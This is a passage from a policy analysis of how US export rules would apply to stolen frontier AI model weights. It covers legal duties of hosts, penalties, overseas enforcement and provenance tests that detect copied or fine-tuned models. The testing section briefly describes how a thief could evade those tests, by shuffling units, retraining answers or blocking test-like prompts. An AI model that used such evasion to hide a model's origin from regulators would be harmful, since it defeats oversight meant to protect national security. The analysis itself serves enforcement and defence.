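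The start-up's best defence is that it didn't know the weights were stolen, but the price counts against that. Training a frontier model takes hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of computing, and developers of closed models do not sell copies through brokers. A buyer who accepts these terms without asking for paperwork has probably ignored an obvious red flag.

If the start-up bought the model in good faith, it still has to stop using it once it learns the weights were stolen, because General Prohibition 10 has no exception for innocent buyers. How much of its own work it can save depends on how it fine-tuned the model. Some developers add an adapter, a small separate file of new weights that leaves the original ones unchanged. In that case, the start-up could delete the stolen weights and keep the adapter, though the adapter would be useless without them. If the start-up adjusted all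 the weights, it cannot separate its work from the stolen material because both are in the same numbers.

The start-up might instead distil the stolen model into a new one. It is difficult to say whether the new model is subject to the EAR, but generating answers to train it on is plainly a use of the stolen model. If the start-up knew about the theft when it generated those answers, it violated General Prohibition 10 even if the new model is uncontrolled.

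### A Chinese state laboratory

The legal case is easiest against a laboratory that works for Chinese military intelligence and stole the weights itself. Because the laboratory knows who the recipient is, the theft violates the EAR even if the weights are EAR99. A specific classification for the weights would remove any argument about whether the laboratory was military or civilian.

A revived rule would make little difference to the laboratory, which would not apply for a licence or answer BIS's letters, but it would affect companies that help the laboratory. A Malaysian data centre that knowingly runs the stolen model for the laboratory is using and storing the item, and an engineering firm that keeps the servers working may be servicing it. General Prohibition 7 also bars American citizens, wherever they work, from knowingly supporting military intelligence in China, even with items that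 are not subject to the EAR.

### A copy the thief posted online

In March 2023 someone posted the weights of Meta's first LLaMA model for anyone to download, about a week after Meta began sharing them with approved researchers. If a thief posted a controlled model's weights the same way, a hosting company in Warsaw could download them knowing where they came from. Whether General Prohibition 10 applies depends on whether the leak counts as publication, which would take the weights outside the EAR.

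The definition in the eCFR favours the host. It requires that the item be available to the public without restrictions on passing it on, but not that the owner consented. Its exceptions for certain encryption software and firearm files suggest that BIS can keep posted material under export control when it wants to.

BIS's past reasoning supports the same conclusion. In 2011 it released some publicly available encryption software from the EAR because any user could already download it and continued jurisdiction served no purpose (Mondaq, 2011). Chan Robles' *15 C.F.R. Supplement No. 1 to Part 734* reproduces older official guidance under which the EAR did not cover technology "made public by the transaction in question". On that view, a thief in Virginia would commit an export violation by quietly selling a model to a single buyer, but not by posting it directly to a public website.

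BIS could reply that a leaked file is still restricted, because the owner's legal rights limit who may copy it. But copyright also limits the copying of library books, and the definition treats a book in a public library as published. The relevant restrictions seem to be those attached to access, such as a confidentiality agreement. BIS's better argument is that a thief should not be able to end a national security control by releasing the stolen file to the public. That is a good reason to change the definition, but a court may not interpret the present one that way, especially if someone faces prison.

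BIS might also rely on section 764.2(e), the companion to General Prohibition 10. The section covers an item that someone has exported "or that is otherwise subject to the EAR", so BIS might argue that it applies to an exported item even if that item is no longer subject to the EAR. But the word "otherwise" suggests that the exported item must still be subject to the EAR. Under either reading, posting the file later would not excuse an earlier unlicensed export.

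If a leak counts as publication, it could loosen controls on other models as well as the stolen one, because it could raise 4E091's moving floor. The floor depends on how many operations published methods would need to match the leaked model, and the Bureau of Industry and Security noted in 2025 that closed developers had proprietary methods that got more ability from the same computing power. If a leaked model took 5 × 10^26 operations to train and published methods are half as efficient, the floor would rise to 10^27, and rivals' closed models below that level would become eligible for release from control.

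The leak would also give other developers more freedom to build on the stolen model. They could add training of up to 25 percent of the floor, here 2.5 × 10^26 operations, without the result falling under 4E091. If they trained new models on its answers, they would no longer have to count the operations used to train the stolen model.

BIS could limit the damage, since developers could not rely on the floor without official guidance or a classification, but fixing the text would be safer. A revived rule could keep weights controlled even after someone posted them without the owner's permission, as the EAR does for firearm files, and could exclude leaked models from the floor. The first change would be harder to defend because it would restrict people in the United States from sharing a file that is already public, which raises the free-speech problem that the 2025 rule avoided. It would also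 do little once thousands of people had a copy, though it might still deter large commercial hosts, which have more to lose and have the chips to serve the model to many customers.

### What BIS could ask for

A revived rule could directly impose some duties on an unauthorised host, but BIS could get anything else it wanted from the host only by offering leniency or threatening its business.

| What BIS might want | Could a rule require it? | Basis or obstacle |
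|---|---|---|
| No reexport or transfer without a licence | Yes | The licence requirement follows American weights abroad |
| No further use or storage | Yes, once the host knows of a violation | General Prohibition 10 |
| An application before any further dealing | Yes | BIS can permit what General Prohibition 10 would otherwise forbid |
| Records of where the file came from and went | Yes, if the rule names such hosts | The record-keeping rules cover people abroad whom the EAR requires to keep records |
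| Deletion of every copy, with proof | Mainly through pressure | BIS can make it a condition of permission or a settlement |
| Inspection of the site | Through pressure | The host, and normally its government, must agree |
| Names of customers who only sent prompts | Through pressure | They received a service, not a copy |
| A search, a seizure of servers or an arrest | No | BIS has no police powers in another country |

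General Prohibition 10 forbids a host that knows about the violation to store or "dispose of" the weights, so on a literal reading the host breaks the rule whether it keeps the file or deletes it. BIS would be very unlikely to punish a company for deleting stolen weights, though it might object if the company also destroyed evidence.

Under Part 764, anyone may notify BIS of a violation and ask permission to do what the prohibition forbids. Returning an unlawfully exported item to the United States requires only notification. That procedure works for a machine, but returning a copy of the weights achieves nothing if the host keeps another. A new rule could give hosts standing permission to isolate the file, preserve the logs and then delete the file on BIS's instructions.

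A host that discovers stolen weights does not currently have to report them, although Part 764 invites reports. A company that believes it has itself broken the rules can disclose this voluntarily, normally with a full account within 180 days, and BIS treats the disclosure as a mitigating factor. A revived rule could make reporting compulsory and set a much shorter deadline, since anyone with access can copy the weights in half an hour.

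The requirement to apply for a licence is effectively a ban, because BIS would almost never license a host to keep stolen weights and the application would amount to a confession. In practice, a host with a good excuse could use the application to tell BIS what happened and get instructions. Lying to BIS during an investigation is a separate violation.

### The penalties

A criminal conviction requires a wilful violation and carries a fine of up to $1 million per violation, and individuals can also be imprisoned. The maximum civil penalty per violation is $374,474, as adjusted for inflation in January 2025, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater.

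The value of a transaction in stolen weights is hard to determine. For a cloud company that charges its tenant $40,000 a month, the obvious measure is the hosting contract, and the fixed maximum would probably apply. If a broker sold the model for $50 million, the maximum would be twice that, or $100 million. BIS might even try to use what the developer spent on training, although nobody paid that amount for the stolen copy.

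A denial order can do more harm than a fine. It can bar a company from any transaction involving items subject to the EAR, and bar other companies from supplying it with those items. BIS can issue a denial order as a penalty, or temporarily to prevent an imminent violation. Because most advanced chips are subject to the EAR worldwide, a data centre under a full denial order could not lawfully buy new chips or have its existing ones repaired with American parts.

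The Entity List has a similar effect on supply and is easier for BIS to use, because it doesn't require a violation. The government needs reasonable cause to believe, based on specific facts, that a company is involved, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved, in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy interests. Knowingly running a stolen frontier model for a foreign army would surely qualify, even if the weights were EAR99.

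The threat that matters most to a commercial host is losing its chip supply. A data centre with 5,000 H200s, at roughly $30,000 each, has $150 million invested in chips that it will want to replace within a few years. BIS can already threaten to cut off that supply. A classification would add a clear legal duty, the possibility of prosecution, and a way to reach the host's suppliers and customers without listing them one by one.

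### Trade secret and computer crime law

Other American laws cover the theft whether or not the weights need an export licence. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes the intruder but fits poorly when a host only receives the file later. Trade secret law also covers recipients. Under the Economic Espionage Act, a person who knowingly receives or possesses a stolen trade secret, intending to benefit a foreign government, faces up to 15 years in prison, and an organisation can be fined $10 million or three times the secret's value, whichever is greater. The act applies to conduct abroad if the offender is American or an act in furtherance of the offence took place in the United States. The developer can also sue for damages and an injunction against anyone who acquires or uses the weights with reason to know that they were stolen, a lower bar than the EAR's awareness of a high probability.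 The Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2023 lets the President sanction foreigners who knowingly benefit from significant thefts of trade secrets that threaten national security. Trade secret law shares a weakness with the EAR, because weights that a thief has posted online may no longer be secret. None of these laws has a licence requirement, which would let BIS stop a transfer without first proving that anyone stole the file.

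## Could US regulators find the weights and enforce a demand abroad?

BIS would have to find a host with stolen weights before it could enforce anything against it. A copied file is much harder to trace than a missing machine. The copy is identical to the original, which stays where it was, so the developer may not notice the theft. The best evidence is often in the developer's network logs, which show an unusual amount of data leaving unless the thief sent it slowly or erased the records.

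### What an inspector can find

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) monitors foreign buyers mainly through end-use checks, in which an official visits a company to confirm that it is genuine and is using an American item as promised. According to its *Annual Report to Congress*, BIS completed 1,840 checks in 73 countries in the 2025 fiscal year, all but 54 of them after the goods had shipped.

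Specialists in the United States choose which companies to visit, largely from shipping and licensing records. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026), which examined controls on Russia and Belarus, found that the specialists searched millions of shipping records mostly by hand and with spreadsheets. One specialist looked for shipments that were 12 months old, while another went back five years.

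Weights sent over the internet do not appear in these records. The Commerce Department's *China Country Commercial Guide* explains that exporters must file electronic details of almost every listed item they send to China, even if it needs no licence, but this applies only to tangible items. A revived rule could require developers to report their lawful transfers, but those reports would not cover stolen weights.

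Model weights are harder to inspect than servers because they have no serial number for an official to read, and the host may have encrypted them. The host can also move them to another country in less than half an hour, and BIS usually arranges its visits in advance. Even if the inspector finds nothing, the host may have had the weights the day before, and a host that deletes a copy while the inspector watches may have another one elsewhere.

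Inspections would work better at licensed sites. The developer has told BIS where the weights are, and the host has reason to cooperate because it wants to keep them. An inspector could examine the access logs and the limits on outgoing data, and compare the staff list with the vetting records.

### Officers, money and permission

BIS has few people to make such visits. According to a draft amendment that the House Rules Committee (2026) posted in June, BIS had only 11 export control officers abroad in 2025, and dozens of countries had no officer assigned to them. These officers made about 88 percent of that year's checks, or nearly 150 each. The number has since grown. In *FY27 BIS Budget*, Kessler (2026) told Congress in July that BIS had 25 enforcement officials overseas and wanted 65. He also requested $301 million and 669 positions for enforcement, up from $122 million and 299 positions.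 The request for the whole agency was $450 million, up from $235 million, according to Mondaq's *BIS Seeks Significant Funding Increase for FY 2027*.

More money would not solve every enforcement problem. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (2026) found that in fiscal 2024 BIS checked 174 of nearly 1.8 million exports to China and Hong Kong, or about one in 10,000. Most of those exports were presumably ordinary goods, so the low rate is easier to excuse than the audit's other findings. Of the 642 checks that BIS approved for China and Hong Kong over five years, 99 were still open in its computer system, and officers had never carried out 23 of those, which BIS managers learned from the auditors.

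Every visit also depends on the host country's consent. International law forbids a state to enforce its laws on another's territory without permission, so BIS schedules checks with US embassies and foreign governments. Of the 676 checks in the Russia audit, 94 ended as "unverified", a rating used when, for example, the company will not cooperate or the officer cannot find it.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can put pressure on governments that are reluctant to allow end-use checks, as its dealings with China show. China's commerce ministry had historically obstructed these checks, according to former BIS officials cited in Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Seeing ‘Better' End-Use Checks in China* (2022). In October 2022, BIS made a host government's sustained lack of cooperation a ground for putting a company on the Entity List (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2022). Under the timetable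 in Akin Gump's *BIS Announces Significant Changes to How It Administers Unverified and Entity Lists*, a company goes on the Unverified List after 60 days without a check, which warns exporters that BIS could not confirm the company is genuine. After another 60 days, BIS starts the process of adding it to the Entity List.

The ministry became more forthcoming within weeks, and a senior US official was still praising its cooperation two years later (The Star, *Senior US official praises China’s cooperation on export controls for technology transfers*, 2024). The threat seems to have worked because Chinese companies wanted to keep buying American goods. It would work less well on a host that needs nothing more from the United States, and a host could easily hide a file within 120 days.

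BIS is more likely to learn about stolen weights from an intelligence agency, an informer or the developer. Someone might also notice that an unfamiliar chatbot answers much like a well-known American model, but BIS would then need to establish whether the resemblance came from a stolen copy.

### Testing a copy of the weights

Investigators who obtain the file can easily tell whether it is an exact copy. They compute its cryptographic hash, a short code derived from the whole file, and compare it with the hash of the developer's file. But changing a single weight changes the hash, so the comparison fails once someone has fine-tuned or quantised the model.

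*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes a test for altered copies of a model. Developers begin training with random weights, and the test determines whether two models started from different random weights. It relies on the order of the units inside each layer. Reordering the units along with their connections doesn't change a model's answers, so the order is an accident of the random start. Fine-tuning adjusts the units but keeps their order.

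The test pairs each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other. If one model descends from the other, each unit tends to pair with the unit in the same position, whereas the pairing is random if the models are unrelated. In a layer with four units, a perfect match would happen by chance once in 24 tries. Llama 2 7B, one of the models in the study, has 11,008 units in each of 32 such layers, so chance is not a realistic explanation for a close match.

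The researchers compared all 210 pairs among 21 models with the same design. The test identified all 69 related pairs, with a probability of coincidence too small for the software to represent. It identified one descendant even after further training on 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the original amount. It did not falsely link two models that the researchers had trained on the same data from different random starts.

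A thief could defeat this version by shuffling the units, which does not affect the model's answers. Zhu and colleagues therefore designed another version that pairs the units twice, once with each of two sets of weights that a thief would have to shuffle in the same way, and checks whether the pairings agree. It still detected the relationship after they replaced any one of the model's 32 main processing blocks and retrained that block from scratch. This version does not give an exact probability of error, but its results on 141 unrelated pairs of models looked like chance.

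This is strong evidence, but to obtain it investigators need the host's file, which the host must hand over or local police must seize. The developer must also let an examiner use its own weights, which it would be reluctant to do in a foreign court.

A match also wouldn't show how the file crossed the border. If the developer has lawful copies in Virginia, Paris and São Paulo, the thief could have taken any of them. A licence could require the developer to mark each copy by changing a few weights in a pattern unique to that site, so that regulators could trace a leaked copy to its site. The mark would have to survive fine-tuning, and a thief with two copies could compare them to find it.

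### Testing the answers alone

Investigators who can't get the weights may still be able to send the suspect model questions. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) give the suspect and its presumed parent the same random prompts and count how often both models choose the same next token. Unrelated models agree on many tokens too, so the researchers also compare the suspect with unrelated "control" models. They conclude that the suspect descends from the presumed parent only if it agrees with that parent significantly more often than with any of the controls.

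Suppose a suspect model outputs the same token as the stolen model on 620 of 1,000 prompts, and the same token as the most similar control on 540. The gap of 8 percentage points is 3.6 times its standard error of about 2.2 points. If the suspect were no closer to the stolen model than to that control, a gap this large would occur about once in 7,000 tests.

Nikolić and colleagues tested the method on more than 600 models with 30 million to 4 billion parameters. Between 90 and 95 percent of the relationships it reported were real, and it found 80 to 90 percent of those that existed. Between 5 and 10 of every 100 accusations would be false, so the method is useful for choosing whom to investigate but too unreliable to justify a penalty. The researchers warn that heavy fine-tuning can hide a model's origin, and that two unrelated models trained on similar data may give similar outputs.

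*Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) describes a newer method, which takes multiple-choice questions that the original model confidently gets wrong and keeps those on which unrelated models seldom make the same mistake. Teachers likewise detect copying by looking for shared mistakes. On 40 such questions, a fine-tuned version of the Chinese model Qwen 2.5 7B gave the same answer as the original 39 times, and an unrelated model did so 10 times. On 40 random questions, the figures were 32 and 21.

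Across 770 pairs of models, Stemma detected 87.8 percent of the related pairs and wrongly flagged 1 percent of the unrelated ones. On another 1,260 pairs, which tested different ways of deploying the models, it detected 93.5 percent of the related pairs at the same false-alarm rate.

Even a 1 percent false positive rate is a problem if BIS screens many models. Suppose it tests 2,000 models abroad, two of which are stolen copies. At the lower detection rate, it would probably find at least one of the two, but it would also wrongly flag about 20 others, so more than 90 percent of the flagged models would not be stolen copies. BIS could use the result to decide where to look further, but not as proof.

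Both studies assume the host isn't trying to evade the test. A thief could train the model to answer quiz questions differently, or block prompts that look like a test. If a military laboratory keeps its model on a private network, outsiders have no answers to examine.

### Why a distilled model is a different case

Buying enough answers to distil a model can be cheap. At $10 per million tokens, 20 million answers of 1,000 tokens each would cost $200,000. The buyer then has to train its own model on them, and that model will probably match the original on some tasks and fall short on others. A thief who copies the weights instead gets all of the original model's abilities at once.

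Zhu and colleagues count a distilled model as independent of the original, because its weights began from a separate random start. A test that compares answers could still match the two, since the distilled model was trained to imitate the original and may repeat its mistakes. A host with a stolen copy could therefore respond to such a match by claiming that it had only distilled the model. Comparing the weights would settle the question, so a host that refused to let even a neutral expert examine its file would look suspicious.

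Export law also treats distillation and theft of the weights differently. BIS has not traditionally counted buying a model's answers as an export. A customer who distills a model has probably broken the developer's terms of service, and the developer can close the account, but there is no stolen file for BIS to pursue. The developer's logs are the best evidence of distillation because they record who requested the answers. For a stolen copy, the most useful logs are those of outgoing network traffic.

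A revived rule could cover some distilled models through the way it counts training operations. But this would make enforcement harder, because BIS would have to show how much of the training data came from the American model, and only the company that trained the new model would have the records.

### Which hosts depend on American supply?

BIS can threaten a building owner's business even where it cannot enter the building. Khawam argues that export controls can help even after a developer has published its weights, but only at the right chokepoints. The same is true of stolen weights, and the main chokepoint is the supply of chips.

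The November 2026 rule strengthened BIS's position there. According to Morrison Foerster, it restored earlier licence requirements for advanced chips going to Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, in addition to the new requirement for five countries. BIS can therefore put pressure on a cloud company in the United Arab Emirates by delaying its next licence, without publicly accusing it of anything. A French company does not usually need such a licence, so BIS would have to threaten to add it to the Entity List or issue a denial order against it.

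American cloud companies are easier to reach. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, a provider subject to US jurisdiction must produce data it controls in response to a valid warrant, even if the data is in another country. If a tenant has put stolen weights on an American company's servers in Dublin, US investigators can seek them through a US court. The provider can also close the tenant's account under its contract.

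| Host | What it needs from the United States | How it would probably respond |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign site of an American cloud company | Its parent's permission to operate | Comply |
| Commercial cloud company in Europe, the Gulf or Southeast Asia | New chips, repairs and often American customers | Usually comply, unless local law forbids it |
| Start-up that rents its servers | Nothing directly, but its cloud provider may need American chips | Lose its servers if the provider complies |
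| Large Chinese technology company | Some chips, foreign customers and investors | Weigh these against pressure from its own government |
| Chinese military laboratory | Little, especially if it uses Chinese chips | Ignore the demand |
| Criminal group with two servers | Nothing until the servers fail | Ignore the demand |

Threatening to cut off chip sales puts only a host's future purchases at risk, and the few chips needed to run a stolen model may last for years. The threat therefore gives BIS the most influence over commercial data centres, which have to keep buying chips to stay in business and are likely to obey anyway. It gives BIS less influence over a group that wants the model for cyberattacks, because such a group doesn't have to keep buying.

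### What the chip cases suggest

No public case involves a penalty for exporting model weights, so the best available comparison is with chips and chip-making tools. BIS has become much tougher on these exports. Its penalties, including criminal ones, rose from about $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. In February 2026, Applied Materials agreed to pay $252 million, about twice the annual budget of BIS's enforcement unit, for exporting chip-making equipment to a company on the Entity List.

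The largest smuggling case shows how much can get through before an arrest. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro, one of them a co-founder, with conspiring to send $2.5 billion in servers to China through companies in Southeast Asia. At $300,000 for a server with eight advanced chips, $2.5 billion would buy more than 8,000 servers. The court has not yet ruled on the charges.

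Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, describes an even larger affair. According to press reports, an associate of Nvidia's former chief executive helped arrange $12 billion in chip deals between Nvidia and the Chinese company Megaspeed, and some of the chips may have gone to China.

These cases involved heavy equipment, invoices and freight companies. A thief can export weights without any of these, and a buyer needs only two servers to run them. If smugglers can get thousands of servers past US controls, BIS is unlikely to stop someone from sending a file abroad.

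BIS may do better after a theft, because a company that serves the stolen model to the public has customers and bank accounts that investigators can trace. But at its usual pace, BIS would probably not fine the host until the model was obsolete. According to the Inspector General's Russia audit, BIS generally takes four to five years to investigate and close a case. It had closed seven of the 290 cases it opened on Russia and Belarus in the period under review.

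The chip cases also show that BIS collects its largest penalties from companies with assets in the United States. Applied Materials and Cadence Design Systems, which paid BIS $95 million for exporting chip-design software, are both based in California. A Malaysian host with no American assets could refuse to pay, but its managers would risk arrest if they travelled to the United States or a country that would extradite them.

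Local prosecutors can sometimes help. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud, alleging that they had lied to suppliers about where servers would end up. Officials put the servers' value at $390 million. Singapore acted under its own fraud law, so it did not have to enforce American export rules. In July 2025 Malaysia began requiring a permit from its own trade ministry for exports of American AI chips.

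### Local law and American demands

A government may agree that the weights are stolen and still object to an American agency giving orders to a company on its territory. The United States can declare that its law applies to a copy of the weights in Munich, but only German authorities can search a building there, so the usual solution is to ask them. While preparing a formal request for evidence, a member of the Budapest Convention on cybercrime can ask another member to preserve computer data quickly, for at least 60 days. Most European countries and Japan belong to the convention, but China and Russia do not.

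Blocking laws are a more direct obstacle. The European Union's blocking statute of 1996 forbids EU companies from complying with certain foreign laws, mainly US sanctions on Cuba and Iran. The statute does not list the Export Administration Regulations, so it would not stop a German host from deleting weights at BIS's request. The European Commission could propose adding a revived rule to the list, but it would be unlikely to do so to protect a holder of stolen weights. It would be much more likely to act if the US claimed control over weights that a French company had trained itself.

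European laws on evidence and privacy could cause more trouble in practice. A French law of 1968 makes it a crime to hand over commercial or technical documents as evidence for foreign proceedings except through agreed legal channels. Switzerland can prosecute a foreign official who gathers evidence there without permission. Under Article 48 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a foreign authority's order to transfer personal data is enforceable only if it rests on an international agreement, although a company may have another legal ground for the transfer.

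A host in Paris could therefore isolate the weights and block further copies without much legal risk, but should get legal advice before sending BIS its customers' names and prompts. A revived rule would cause fewer conflicts if it had foreign hosts preserve these records and let BIS request them through local authorities.

The conflict would be much sharper in China. Rules from January 2021 let the commerce ministry forbid Chinese companies and individuals to comply with foreign laws it considers unjustified, and let those who suffer losses sue companies that complied. The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, also from 2021, forbids anyone to carry out or help carry out discriminatory foreign measures against Chinese citizens and organisations. The Data Security Law bars companies from giving data stored in China to foreign law enforcement bodies without official approval, even if the companies stole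 the data or bought it from thieves.

China has already made this threat over a similar American notice. After BIS warned companies in May 2025 about using Huawei's Ascend chips, the commerce ministry said anyone who helped enforce the warning could be violating the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law. A multinational with a data centre in Shanghai might face the same dilemma over weights, because BIS could cut off its supply of chips if it kept serving a tenant, and the tenant could sue it in China if it stopped.

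But China has weakened its own objection to extraterritorial controls. In October 2025 it announced rules for foreign companies that trade in goods containing Chinese rare earths or made with Chinese rare-earth technology. According to Mondaq, this was the first time China had systematically applied its export controls abroad, and the rules closely resemble the American ones on foreign direct products and controlled content. A month later, China suspended the rules for a year as part of a truce with the United States. They still showed that other countries can copy an American claim over foreign-made goods and apply it to American companies.

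### Would allied controls work better?

At the end of 2025, model weights were not on any of the main allied control lists: those of the European Union, the United Kingdom, Japan and the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 countries that coordinates controls on arms and dual-use goods. The EU had added items such as quantum computers to its list that September, but not weights. EU governments can still block the export of an unlisted item if they tell the exporter that it may be for military use in a country under an arms embargo, and this power could apply to weights in some cases.

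The main argument for allied controls is that local authorities can enforce them. A German customs officer can get a search warrant for a data centre in Frankfurt, while a BIS officer can only ask to visit. German courts would apply German law, so neither the French law on evidence nor Article 48 of the GDPR would block a local investigation. An allied control could also cover weights that a French laboratory had trained in France, without relying on a long chain of American technology as the 2025 rule did.

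Agreement would take time. Wassenaar works by consensus, and Russia is a member. A smaller group can move faster, but it can still take many months. The United States restricted exports of chip-making equipment to China in October 2022. Japan's corresponding controls took effect in July 2023 and the Dutch ones that September, although the three governments had been negotiating over a small number of well-known companies. At the end of 2025, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security, American and allied controls on this equipment still did not fully match.

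Settling the details would cause further delay. The allies would have to agree on a threshold and keep it current as training methods improve. They would also have to decide which destinations to trust, a question that caused resentment in 2025. Some allies would worry about their own AI companies, which might want to sell weights to customers that Washington distrusts.

Even if negotiations are slow, governments would negotiate the control only once, and the police could then use it to respond to a theft within hours. The better objection is that Malaysia, the United Arab Emirates and China, which are among the most likely places for a stolen copy, do not belong to Wassenaar, so a control in Germany would not apply to a server in any of them.

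The United States could control weights alone at first and reward countries that followed. BIS did this in September 2024 with quantum computers and some advanced chip-making tools, by creating a licence exception for destinations that had adopted equivalent controls. A similar exception for weights would give a Polish host easy access once Poland had its own control, instead of leaving it permanently in a lower tier. The administration can also use its new trade agreements to persuade other countries. According to BIS's annual report, several of these agreements commit the other country to align its export controls with American ones and cooperate on enforcement.

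Even if allies adopted their own export controls, a company in Warsaw that obtained stolen weights and ran them only in Poland might not violate those controls, because European export laws mainly restrict what leaves the EU. The developer would have a better remedy under the EU's 2016 directive on trade secrets. It covers a company that knew, or should have known, that someone had obtained the secret unlawfully, and it lets a national court forbid the company to use the secret while the case continues. A Polish court could issue that order even if no government had classified the weights.
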